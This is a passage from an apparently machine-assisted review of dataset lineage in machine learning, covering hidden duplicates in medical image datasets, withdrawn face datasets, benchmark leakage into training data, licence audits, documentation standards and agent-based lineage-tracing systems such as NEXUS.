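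Masoomi, Al-Kandari and colleagues (2026), in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, built their training data from the COVID-19 Radiography Database, the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, ChestX-ray14 and RSNA. As the table shows, the Radiography Database has included the Image Data Collection, and RSNA is part of ChestX-ray14. The researchers removed duplicates by comparing filenames and related fields. They acknowledge that this can miss copies that were resized or saved in another format, and they leave a fuller search for future work.

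They took more care than many earlier teams. They left out X-rays of children and tried to keep all of a patient's images together, in either the training or the validation data. But some of the public datasets had no patient identifiers, so they could not always keep a patient's images together.

Their model was 96.8% accurate on 847 public images set aside for validation and 93.7% accurate on 320 X-rays from Adan Hospital in Kuwait. They attribute the drop, equivalent to about ten of the hospital's images, to differences between the hospital's X-rays and the public ones. This is plausible. Arias-Garzón and colleagues blamed X-ray equipment when an earlier model of theirs did well in testing but poorly in a Colombian hospital. However, hidden copies could also have raised the 96.8% figure, and these two results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The 93.7% figure is more trustworthy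 because the hospital's X-rays are not public and so are very unlikely to have been in the training data.

### A measured effect in brain scans

Kaggle hosts a Brain Tumor MRI Dataset with separate training and test images. According to its description, the second version has no leakage between the two. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports that 79% of the test images have a copy in the training data, usually mirrored or rotated, which can inflate test results.

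Many of the copies come from a collection on figshare, a site where researchers share data. The Kaggle dataset contains 1,755 of the figshare images two to five times each, typically once as a mirrored greyscale image and once as an unmirrored colour one. Different scans of the same patient were also divided between the training and test data, and all but two of the 917 test images from figshare show a patient who is also in the training data.

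The researchers then regrouped the scans so that each patient's images were all on the same side of the train-test split. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 3.6 percentage points for fine-tuned models, and by 3.3 to 7.8 points for models that used fixed features from an existing network. The drop was concentrated among images that had previously had a copy, or another scan of the same patient, in the training data.

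This is stronger evidence than the comparison between public and hospital X-rays, because all the scans came from the same dataset, so a change of hospital cannot explain the result. An effect this large could account for the whole gap in the Kuwaiti study, although that does not mean it did.

Some teams now expect to find copies when they combine datasets. *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images* describes merging nine public collections with 77,719 images in total. Its authors note that public collections often reuse each other's scans, and they searched for exact and near copies before training.

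### Face datasets after their withdrawal

Copies of a dataset can also outlast the original. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft dataset for face recognition, and DukeMTMC was a Duke University dataset for tracking people across several cameras. Their makers took both offline in April 2019, after an investigation by Harvey and Laplace raised ethical concerns about how they had collected the data and how others were using it. Microsoft told the press that its "research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects.

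In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied how researchers used these two datasets and a third from 2007, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They listed the datasets' derivatives, by which they meant both derived datasets and models trained on the original data. They then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to find papers that cited the three datasets or their derivatives. Peng read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which dataset each had actually used.

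One study analysed 41 derivatives of datasets such as LFW and DukeMTMC, consisting of 35 datasets and six types of trained model. Twenty-one made a new application possible. For example, one team added masks to the faces in LFW so that others could work on recognising people who wear them. DukeMTMC-ReID consists of pictures of individual people cropped from the original DukeMTMC videos, and researchers used it much more often than DukeMTMC itself. It took little work to make, because a program could crop the pictures using existing labels.

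Withdrawal did not stop people from using the data. Peng and colleagues found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers published in 2020. They had sampled about a fifth of the citing papers, so the full numbers may be nearer 270 and 365. Most of this use was through derivatives. Five derived datasets with MS-Celeb-1M images and two with DukeMTMC images were still available, and 20 GitHub repositories still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

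Meanwhile, the record of where the images came from was getting worse. The official MS-Celeb-1M page contained only filler text, and the DukeMTMC page no longer loaded. Neither dataset's creators had clearly told people to stop using the data. Someone who followed a link from a derivative dataset to its source might therefore learn nothing about the original or why it was no longer available.

Peng and colleagues write that they are "not aware of a systematic way to find all derivatives". As they read the papers, they kept finding derivatives that were missing from their original list. Papers often did not specify clearly which dataset they had used, and no system tracked what people had built from a dataset. They therefore treat all their counts as lower bounds.

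Trained models are the hardest derivatives of a dataset to account for in a claim that two systems were trained on separate data. Two teams that start from models in different GitHub repositories may both be building on MS-Celeb-1M, even if neither has downloaded it.

### Test questions in preference data

To improve a language model's answers, developers often train it on preference data, which consists of prompts, alternative answers and judgements of which answers are better. UltraFeedback is a popular dataset of this kind. In their lineage study, Li and colleagues found that it contained exact copies of 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

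UltraFeedback contains questions taken directly from TruthfulQA. The tracing program found this link by reading documentation, so UltraFeedback's makers probably had not hidden it. But a team that builds on UltraFeedback may pass the questions on without knowing it. A model trained on them could then score high on TruthfulQA without being any more truthful on other questions.

Li and colleagues show that the questions leaked, but they do not trace them any further. They do not report whether the leak changed any particular model's score, and they do not mention a corrected version of UltraFeedback.

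Questions from TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, spread through a chain of datasets. Open-Platypus contains 564 of the 799 questions. OpenHermes-2.5, which drew on Open-Platypus, contains 498, and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, which drew on OpenHermes-2.5, contains 371. In this chain, only Open-Platypus used TheoremQA directly.

Correcting UltraFeedback would be fairly easy, since anyone can search for 811 known questions and delete them. But that would not remove them from the datasets other people have already derived from it, just as taking MS-Celeb-1M offline left its derivatives in circulation.

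### Which cases people discover

Case reports can show that hidden reuse happens and how, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people report only the cases they discover. The COVID-19 review comes closest to giving a rate. Of the 61 papers in its first version, 13 tested a model on data that was supposed to come from a different source, and the reviewers found that one of those 13 had tested on its training data.

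A sample of 13 is too small for a reliable estimate, and it was not random. The reviewers had excluded 258 papers, mostly because the papers did not document their methods well enough. Hidden overlap could be more common among those papers, since a team that keeps poor records is less likely to know where its images came from. Of the 61 papers, 32 used private data, which outsiders usually cannot compare with other datasets.

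Popular datasets also get more scrutiny. Peng and colleagues chose MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC because they were the most cited withdrawn datasets on their list, and Li and colleagues started from datasets with many downloads, likes and citations. Copies in a dataset that few people use could go unnoticed for years. If nobody has reported an overlap between two such datasets, the most likely reason may be that nobody has looked for one.

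## Audits of documentation and licences

An auditor checks the records of every dataset on a list, including datasets that nobody has complained about. Audits can therefore measure how often records are missing or wrong, which a handful of case reports cannot do. Most large audits have examined licences, because a licence is one of the few pieces of documentation that should pass from a dataset to anything made from it.

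A licence sets out what others may do with a dataset and on what conditions. An attribution condition requires people who reuse the data to credit its source. A share-alike condition requires them to release any copy or adaptation under the same licence. Wikipedia's text is released under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence with both conditions. A question-answering dataset made from Wikipedia articles should therefore credit Wikipedia and have a CC BY-SA licence. If it has no licence, or a permissive one such as MIT or Apache 2.0 that allows almost any use, someone probably dropped the share-alike condition and may have dropped the credit too.

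A licence helps an auditor find a dataset's unknown ancestor only if its terms are distinctive. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, so a dataset that comes with those terms very probably contains output from an OpenAI model. An auditor who notices that a licence has become looser must already know the parent, because the change shows up only in a comparison with the parent's licence. A missing licence gives no hint of which dataset the parent might be.

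### The Data Provenance Initiative

The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of volunteers with backgrounds in machine learning and law. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 44 collections of text for fine-tuning language models, which together contain 1,858 datasets. The collections, which experts chose for their wide use, include FLAN, CodeAlpaca and ShareGPT, all of which were used in Tulu 2 or Tulu 3.

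For each dataset, the annotators gathered every licence they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to code and data), in the paper and in the collection's documentation. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data rather than to the code published with it. A label on Hugging Face counted only if the makers had uploaded it. The annotators recorded the type of licence and whether it allows commercial use, requires attribution or requires share-alike. If a dataset had several licences, they took the strictest term on each point, and if they found none, they recorded the licence as unspecified.

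They also scanned about 500 papers by hand to find out where the text had originally come from. This part of the audit is more directly relevant to lineage than the licences are. Wikipedia was a source for about 15% of the datasets (roughly 270), and another 7% used web pages that the datasets' creators did not identify. Mahari and colleagues write that after several rounds of repackaging, the original sources "are often lost or not well known".

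The three websites specified no licence for between 69% and 72% of their datasets. The audit found licences for most of these, which reduced the figure to about 30%. Most of the licences require attribution and about a third require share-alike, so if everyone followed these conditions, a large proportion of derived datasets would list their parent datasets.

The audit's best-known finding is that 66% of the Hugging Face licences it analysed fell in a different use category (commercial, non-commercial, academic-only or unspecified) from the one the authors had chosen. The published counts, which give 65%, do not support the conclusion that somebody had altered two thirds of the licences.

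| Hugging Face label compared with the audit | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 655 | 35% |
| No licence on Hugging Face, but the audit found one | 894 | 48% |
| A licence on Hugging Face, but the audit found none | 175 | 9% |
| Two licences in different categories | 134 | 7% |

About three quarters of the mismatches are missing labels. The last row contains the 134 outright contradictions. In 122 of these, Hugging Face showed a licence that allows commercial use although the dataset's authors had ruled it out. These 122 datasets, 7% of the total, best fit the idea of a loosened licence. Mahari and colleagues also report that 27% of the Hugging Face labels were too permissive. Their figure is higher because they treat a missing label as looser than a restrictive licence, and a commercial label as looser than none.

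Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data. This clerical error could just as easily happen with a dataset that its makers had collected from scratch.

OpenAI's terms made up 12.3% of the licences in the audit, second only to CC BY-SA 4.0 at 15.7%. The terms are strictly a contract, but the annotators counted them as a licence. An engineer who found these terms on the training data of both channels would know that the teacher models probably came from OpenAI, but not whether they were the same model.

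The audit did not measure overlap. Mahari and colleagues state that some of the collections share datasets and examples. They kept the duplicates to preserve each collection's formatting and filtering choices, which may differ. For example, the audit lists both OpenOrca and the FLAN collection from which it was made. Both entries could have complete and accurate licences and still contain the same questions. The duplicates also affect the percentages, since a popular dataset with a missing licence may count several times.

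### From licences to the terms of sources

The Initiative's later audit covered 3,916 datasets: 3,717 of text, 95 of speech and 104 of video. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced each dataset's documentation to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of repositories, websites and papers. They then compared each dataset's licence with the terms of those sources, such as the rules of a website or of a model that generated the text.

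About a quarter of the text datasets and a third of the speech and video datasets had non-commercial licences. But by amount of data, 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video had a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. 79% of the text, 55% of the speech and 65% of the video had such a restriction on a source even though the dataset's own licence was permissive or unspecified.

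These figures give large datasets more weight, so a few of them may account for much of the result. A whole dataset also counts as restricted if any one of its sources is restricted. Even so, the gap between licences and source terms is large in all three media, which suggests that a source's conditions are often not carried over to the dataset's licence.

A dataset's sources are more informative than the restrictions on its use when assessing a claim that two systems were trained on separate data. YouTube supplied 71% of the video and 69% of the speech. Among synthetic text datasets, 15.0% came from an unspecified version of ChatGPT and 14.4% from GPT-4. An engineer who trained two speech recognisers on large public datasets from different makers could easily be using YouTube for both, even if the datasets' licences differed.

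### How many links publishers declare

Reading papers by hand is slow, so later studies have mostly relied on the machine-readable metadata that publishers provide on Hugging Face. These studies cover far more datasets and models but find surprisingly few links between them.

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. Only 308 mentioned their datasets directly, so the researchers used a language model to find dataset names in the descriptions of the underlying models and checked its answers by hand. This gave them 2,406 datasets. They then looked into where these datasets came from and recorded only 68 cases of one dataset coming from another.

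Read literally, this would mean that at least 97% of the datasets had no parent, which is hard to believe when Tulu 3's first-stage mixture alone has 19 named components. The study traced software libraries far more easily, starting with 6,089 and finding another 2,773 that they depend on. Applications list their libraries in a standard file and usually won't run if one is missing, whereas a dataset still works if its maker forgets to name its parent.

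In August 2025, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada collected the records of 1,922,385 models for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Of these records, 136,890 (7.1%) listed at least one training dataset. More of them, 29.6%, listed the model that the publisher had started from.

Many of the 1.9 million models are probably experiments that nobody uses, so 7.1% may be too low for the models an engineer would consider. The study also covers a more popular group of 152,246 models, which are those with at least one "like" and the models they were built on. Of these, 39,942 (26%) had a traceable training dataset, declared either by their own publisher or by the publisher of an earlier model in the chain. An engineer could not use these records to check whether any of the other three quarters shared a training set with another model.

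Even when publishers name their datasets, the names are not always usable. Publishers of this group of models listed 12,514 distinct dataset names, and the researchers could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the site. Some names left out the organisation that had posted the dataset, which makes them ambiguous when several people have posted versions of the same dataset.

Starting models are often poorly documented too. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) examined the records of 2,214 papers about small or adapted language models. Only 18.1% combined usable evidence about the starting model with released material such as weights or code. Experts who checked 200 records could confirm the starting model's family in 158 cases, but the specific model in only 56. Two channels whose records name the same family may have started from the same model, but an engineer would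 need more exact records to be sure.

### What happens to licences downstream

The Queen's group also followed licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to applications on GitHub. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They found that only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a share-alike model, while 82.8% of permissive licences stayed permissive.

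*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces 232,270 chains. Each consists of a dataset, a model whose publisher lists that dataset as training data, and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. The researchers calculated survival rates from the remaining 87,639.

Permissive licences remained in place from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Share-alike licences did so in 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%), and every other type of licence that imposes real obligations did so in less than 7%. For example, 4,849 chains begin with the Wikipedia dataset, and only 86 of them kept its conditions through to the application. Most of the losses happened between the dataset and the model.

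The 95.1% may be weak evidence of careful record-keeping. In the group's 2025 study, 90.6% of the licences in GitHub repositories were permissive, so most chains would end in a permissive licence whatever the dataset's licence was. There is also less separate evidence than the number of chains suggests. The popular model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 listed training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications. If every combination passed the study's filters, it would account for 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total.

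A more basic problem with treating licence loss as a sign of hidden reuse is that licence conditions also disappear when reuse is disclosed. In every one of these chains, the model's publisher had openly listed the dataset. Some of the changes may not be mistakes, because courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it.

The chains also don't show how licences change when people make one dataset from another, the step that matters most for dataset lineage. Mahari and colleagues report that people frequently replace share-alike licences with stricter or looser ones when they repackage collections, but they don't give a rate.

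A copied credit is better evidence of ancestry than a type of licence, because it names the source. In *Permissive-Washing*, Jewitt and colleagues took datasets with a full licence text and a copyright notice, and searched for the notice in the files of models trained on them. They found it in 16 of 58 cases. Since all 58 links were already known, this is a small test of how well notices reveal ancestry. Someone relying on notices alone would have missed 42 of the links (72%). Applications preserved the notice of a model they used in 121 of 2,104 cases.

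The most useful finding for separation claims may be how often the same few datasets recur. *Don't Trust the Label* found no declared licence for ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In the study, 243 models list it as training data, and 208 of them have a licence of their own. Two vision models with different makers, names and licences could therefore both have been trained on ImageNet-1K. Their licences would not show this, but their lists of training datasets would, if the publishers had filled them in.

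### What a mismatch or a clean licence can show

A licence mismatch is a reason to look more closely at a dataset's records, but not evidence that two datasets share content. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 12,180 GitHub repositories and the 3,988 models and 708 datasets behind them, and found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains. Many of these conflicts involved a missing licence, or differences between the patent and attribution terms of MIT and Apache 2.0. Two datasets with no shared content could both be part of such a conflict.

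Correct licensing does not show that two datasets are separate. Suppose two teams each build a reading test from Wikipedia, credit it properly and release the result under CC BY-SA. A licence auditor would find nothing wrong with either dataset, even if every passage in one were also in the other.

Selecting datasets by licence may even increase overlap. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) used the Initiative's tools to choose datasets that had an open licence, came only from recognised public-domain sources and contained no text written by a model. Such a filter is a sensible way to reduce legal risk, but relatively few datasets pass it, so two teams that applied it would probably choose many of the same ones.

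Auditors trace datasets to their sources to check licences, and this tracing is the part of an audit that can refute a separation claim, because it can reveal a common source whatever the licences say.

### Records that could carry lineage

Several standard forms of documentation can record a dataset's parents. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the best known, the datasheet, which is a list of questions for dataset makers. The questions include whether the data is a sample from a larger set and whether it relies on other datasets, so honest answers would often reveal a parent. However, Gebru and colleagues state that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or as proof of what a dataset contains. They also wanted makers to write the answers by hand, to encourage reflection, and software cannot easily follow links through free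 text.

Hugging Face's equivalent is the dataset card. Makers can add metadata to the card, such as the dataset's licence and language, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*. The documentation for projspec, a program that reads these cards, lists "source_datasets" as a possible field. A maker could use that field to name a dataset's parents, and software could then follow the names from card to card.

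Many dataset makers leave even simple documentation fields empty. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covers 554,300 Hugging Face datasets, of which 10.2% have an entry for language and 12.9% have one for task. The source field is unlikely to be much fuller, because naming a dataset's sources takes more knowledge than naming its language.

Older studies found the same weakness in the text of the cards. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that 71.52% of 6,758 datasets had no card at all, and that only 18% of the cards it examined documented the source of the data. Popular datasets have more complete cards. According to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with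 no downloads. A popular dataset's card may therefore be worth checking, but an empty source field on an obscure dataset is almost no evidence that it has no parent dataset.

A website's design also affects what people document. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) gives licence information a completeness score of 0.48 on Hugging Face, 0.68 on Kaggle, and 1.00 on both OpenML and the UCI repository. It attributes high scores partly to site metadata that includes a field for the information. A prominent field for parent datasets might also help, although many makers would probably name only the dataset they had downloaded. Even a correct link may point to a dataset that is no longer available, as with the withdrawn face datasets.

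Croissant is a newer format for describing machine learning datasets in a way that software can read. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) released in February, can link a dataset, a file or a single record to its source data. It can also record the processing steps and the people or programs responsible. If dataset makers filled in these fields, software could draw much of a lineage graph without anyone reading a paper.

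Platforms can work out a dataset's file structure from its files, but they have to get its history from its makers. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) checked 602 papers about datasets for the information needed to complete 30 Croissant fields. On average, a paper had enough information for 64% of the fields. Names, descriptions and creators were almost always included, but fewer than a quarter of the papers gave the data collection period.

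Starting in 2026, the machine learning conference NeurIPS requires authors who submit a dataset to include Croissant's "responsible AI" fields. That should improve the records of new research datasets, but people created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025, and most of those never go through a conference. Arda and colleagues also tested 24 systems that draft the metadata automatically from a paper. The systems did worst on long descriptive fields, which required combining information from several parts of the paper. Systems such as NEXUS also trace sources automatically.

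Software developers have a similar record called a bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Two standards for such lists, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI. Jewitt and colleagues point out in *Don't Trust the Label* that both could represent the whole chain from dataset to application, but that nothing fills them in automatically.

The Stack v2, a collection of source code for training language models, is an example of good record-keeping. It comes from Software Heritage, an archive of public code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that each file has permanent identifiers for its contents and for the project version it came from, along with the repository's name and any licences a scanner detected. Two teams that kept these identifiers could compare them to find identical files without exchanging any code,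 but they would miss files that one of them had edited.

Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure, mostly as summaries. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed the same year, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets from January 2026, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developers used synthetic data. A developer could name a merged collection in such a summary without listing everything that went into it. The code-tracing paper notes that a summary "is not a searchable corpus" and calls for developers to disclose their training data or at least a searchable index. Neither requirement would normally cover a pedestrian detector, which is not a general-purpose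 or generative model, so an engineer who wanted such a summary for two detectors would have to ask for it in the contract.

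## Automated reconstruction of dataset family graphs

An auditor tracing a dataset by hand reads its card, paper and code repository, then does the same for every source they name, and for each of those sources' own sources. Language models can now do most of this reading. Several research groups have built systems of agents (language models that can search the web and use other software) and used them to draw lineage graphs with hundreds or thousands of entries.

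### How the agents trace a dataset

Li and colleagues posted the first version of their lineage study in April 2026. Their system keeps a queue of datasets and runs each one through the same steps.

1. The program skips any dataset it has already processed and checks that the others exist on Hugging Face. It dates each dataset by its upload or its paper, whichever came first.
2. An agent reads the dataset card and picks out links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other agents fetch these documents, and a filter removes material that it treats as noise.
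3. Several tracing agents read the remaining text and list the datasets that the makers actually used. Their instructions tell them to leave out datasets that a paper mentions only as benchmarks or for comparison. For each source they record its name, how the makers used it, a level of confidence and the supporting evidence.
4. Another agent merges these records and tries to match each informal name to one exact Hugging Face identifier, searching the web if the name is ambiguous.
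5. The same agent discards any source that is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it, along with low-confidence claims that have no checkable evidence. Human experts review other low-confidence claims.
6. The sources that remain join the queue, and the program repeats the steps for each of them. A branch ends at a dataset with no known source or one released before 2020.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finds the documents and extracts the sources, because a mistake there creates a false link. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is faster, does the bulk reading, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matches the names.

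Matching dataset names is difficult. Prime Intellect named "Skywork Math" as the source for SYNTHETIC-2, and the program matched that name to Skywork-OR1-RL-Data. The match is probably right, because the two datasets share many Omni-MATH problems. A wrong match would have given SYNTHETIC-2 another dataset's whole ancestry.

The filter in step 2 may remove useful evidence. It strips out each dataset card's metadata header, where a maker would fill in the "source_datasets" field, and any blocks of code. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), a similar study of language models, found evidence for 2,142 of its 9,112 links (23.5%) only in training code and scripts. A system that reads only prose would miss links like these.

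### What the graph contains

Li and colleagues started with 83 popular text datasets, chosen mainly by downloads, likes and citations. Their published list has 83 entries but names two datasets twice. The program expanded these into a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. About half of the datasets (212) are roots.

A few old datasets have many direct descendants. The MATH dataset is a direct source for 19 others, GSM8K for 14 and NuminaMath for 13. Datasets are also often built from datasets in other subjects. Of 185 links that lead into science datasets, only 30 come from other science datasets, so a science dataset and a coding dataset may share sources.

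The same laboratory released an earlier version of the system in December 2025. It is part of *OpenDataArena*, a platform that ranks fine-tuning datasets by training models on them. The platform's lineage explorer, a web tool, shows a dataset's ancestors as an interactive diagram. For OmniThought-0528, a set of worked solutions from Alibaba, the diagram shows 43 datasets in the first four layers.

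That version started from 70 datasets at the top of the platform's rankings and reached 411 datasets with 941 links. The graph for the 30 best mathematics datasets includes 378 of the 411, and the graph for the ten best science datasets includes 331, so at least 298 are in both. Some of the starting datasets were in more than one ranking, and a few merged collections with dozens of sources probably account for much of the overlap. Even so, two popular datasets on different subjects can easily share ancestors, and the question is then how much material they inherited from those ancestors.

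### Two routes to one ancestor

CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction is a set of programming questions and answers. Li and colleagues trace it to CodeAlpaca-20k by two routes:

- CodeAlpaca-20k → a reposted copy → evol-codealpaca-v1 → Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K → CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction
- CodeAlpaca-20k → Evol-Instruct-Code-80k-v1 → CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction

CodeAlpaca also reached Tulu 3 by the longer route, through the Magicoder dataset that Tulu 3 incorporated. Suppose an engineer trained one channel on Tulu 3 and another on Evol-Instruct-Code-80k-v1. The graph would show CodeAlpaca as an ancestor of both channels, although it is three or four steps back from Tulu 3 and neither dataset's maker worked from the other's data.

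The graph does not show how much of CodeAlpaca is left at the end of each route. "Evol" refers to a method in which a language model rewrites questions to make them harder, so a search for identical text might find very little.

Omni-MATH reaches Caco-1.3M by two routes, one through DeepScaleR and the other through Big-Math. Li and colleagues found 79.48% of the benchmark's 4,406 questions in DeepScaleR, 57.97% in Big-Math and 37.95% in Caco-1.3M. DeepScaleR and Big-Math together contain at least 3,502 of the questions and perhaps all of them, so between 38% and 48% of those questions also reached Caco-1.3M with their wording intact.

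The documents identified possible parent datasets, and text matching measured how much of their text the derived dataset had inherited. If two parents contain the same question, neither method can show which one supplied it.

Li and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that contamination "inevitably" passes from a dataset to its descendants. Their tables list paths from benchmarks to 21 datasets, but list measured leaks in only 15. The makers of the other six, such as DeepMath-103K, could have removed or reworded the test questions.

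One result in the same tables points to a gap in the graph. Fast-Math-R1-SFT contains 214 Omni-MATH questions, and every path listed for them runs through Light-R1-SFTData, which contains only 122. At least 92 questions must have come from somewhere else. They may have come from a different release of Light-R1-SFTData, or through OpenR1-Math-220k, another source of Fast-Math-R1-SFT, if that dataset includes the same contest problems.

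### Duplicates inside one dataset

The same records can also enter a dataset twice, by two routes. Li and colleagues measured this by counting records with exactly the same instruction, input and output. The duplicate rate was above 1% in 17 of the 83 starting datasets and highest in open-instruct-v1, at 46.48%. Open-instruct-v1 draws on both Self-Instruct and Alpaca, which itself has Self-Instruct as a source.

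The 46.48% figure is the rate of duplication within open-instruct-v1, not its overlap with another dataset. A dataset can repeat half its records and share none of them with a second dataset, and two identical datasets could each have a redundancy rate of zero.

The rate matters to someone who is paying to train on the same records twice. The pattern behind the rate is more useful for judging a claim that two systems were trained on separate data, because dataset makers who don't notice they have included a source twice are unlikely to list it properly for anyone else.

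### NEXUS and its wider definition of a source

LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the Korean company LG, built a system called NEXUS to estimate the legal risk of using a dataset. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts from a dataset's web page, searches for its licence and its sources, and then does the same for each source until it finds no more sources.

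Unlike Li and colleagues, they count anything that contributed to a dataset as a dependency. The graph has six kinds of entry: datasets, publishers such as newspapers, platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, AI models, software, and sources that the datasets' makers described too vaguely to identify. If GPT-4 wrote the answers in two datasets, this graph shows GPT-4 as a common ancestor of both, which a graph of datasets alone would not show.

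Under the broader definition, the agent found 13,817 dependencies starting from 3,612 datasets. Only 33.9% of these dependencies were themselves datasets. Another 25.6% were models, software and platforms, and the remaining 40% or so were publishers and vaguely described sources.

Some of these shared entries are weak evidence of shared data. Two teams may both have hired workers through Mechanical Turk to label different photographs. A vague entry such as "web data" is even harder to interpret, because it could refer to the same pages in two datasets or to different ones. An engineer who finds a common ancestor in such a graph has to check what kind of entry it is.

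### The worst-case rule

For each entry in the graph, the system gives a score from 1 (riskiest) to 5 (safest) on a list of legal criteria, such as whether the licence allows people to modify the data. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. To include the ancestors, Kim and colleagues replace each score with the lowest one found anywhere in the dataset's graph:

aggregate score = Σ (weight of criterion × lowest score on that criterion among the dataset and all its ancestors)

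Permission to modify the data has a weight of 10%, so a score of 5 on that criterion contributes 0.5 to a dataset's total. If one distant ancestor scores 1, the contribution drops to 0.1, however well the others score. The lowest scores on different criteria can come from different ancestors, so a dataset's aggregate score can be worse than the score of any single entry in its graph.

The system then converts the score into one of seven classes. UltraFeedback has a permissive MIT licence and, when assessed on its own, falls into a class that allows commercial use. Once the agent includes Common Crawl and GPT-4 among the dataset's ancestors, UltraFeedback falls into the lowest class, which Kim and colleagues consider unsuitable for any use.

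Of 2,852 datasets that looked safe for commercial use under their own licences, only 605 (21%) still did after the agent included their ancestors. This result does not measure how much data the datasets inherited, because the rule treats an ancestor that supplied ten records the same as one that supplied ten million. A dataset can also fail because of a model that only helped with the labelling.

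The agent's mistakes also affect scores under this rule, since adding a false ancestor can only lower a dataset's score and missing a real one can only leave it too high. The true number could therefore be above or below 605, depending on which mistake is more common.

### Lawyers against the agent

NEXUS is unusual in having a published test of how well it finds sources. Kim and colleagues randomly picked 216 of the 1,000 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face. Five legal experts, each with at least 31 hours of training in similar tasks, searched for the dependencies of each dataset, then pooled and discussed their answers to produce a reference list.

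The team compared the agent with five professional lawyers who had at least 20 hours of training and split the datasets equally. It also tested the September 2024 versions of two general-purpose systems with web access, ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity Pro.

| | Score on dependencies | Score on licence terms | Time per dataset | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS agent | 81.04% | 95.83% | 53 seconds | $0.29 |
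| Lawyers | 64.19% | 87.73% | 40 minutes | $207 |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.24% | 22.22% | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25.00% | 39.81% | | |

From these scores, Kim and colleagues conclude that the human experts overlooked more than 35% of the dependencies and the agent fewer than 19%. But the score is a Jaccard index, which divides the number of correct answers by the number of different items on the two lists combined. It penalises wrong additions as well as omissions, so the percentages are not quite miss rates.

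If a dataset has ten true dependencies, an agent that finds nine and adds a wrong one scores 9 out of 11, or 82%, although it missed only 10%. An agent that finds eight and adds nothing scores 80% and missed 20%. Because wrong additions also lower the score, the figures of 35% and 19% are upper limits on what the lawyers and the agent missed from the reference list, and the true rates may be much lower. *Unveiling NEXUS* (Sohn, Jo and colleagues, 2025), LG's announcement of the system, describes the same result more carefully as a difference in accuracy of about 17 percentage points.

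The agent outscored the lawyers by enough that it is probably better at this task. Some of its lead may come from how LG defines a "dependency", though, because LG fine-tuned the agent for its own definitions, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a translation tool or a labelling platform counts. The lawyers had training too, but ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity Pro had only a prompt. Those two systems are also now more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

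The Jaccard index is undefined when a dataset has no listed dependencies and the agent reports none. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they scored such cases. If they gave them full marks, an agent could have earned many of its points on datasets with no dependencies to find.

The test's main limit is that the experts who made the reference list could use only published information. If a dataset's maker used a source and never mentioned it, the list would omit it, and an agent that missed it would not be penalized. The test therefore measures how well a system reads the available documents, without measuring how much of a dataset's true ancestry they contain.

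### Errors and odd entries

Li and colleagues do not report precision (the share of their links that are real) or recall (the share of real links that they found). They acknowledge that language models can invent links, and they rely on human reviewers to catch the low-confidence ones, but they do not report how many links the reviewers checked or rejected. Any false links that the model proposed with high confidence would enter the graph without review.

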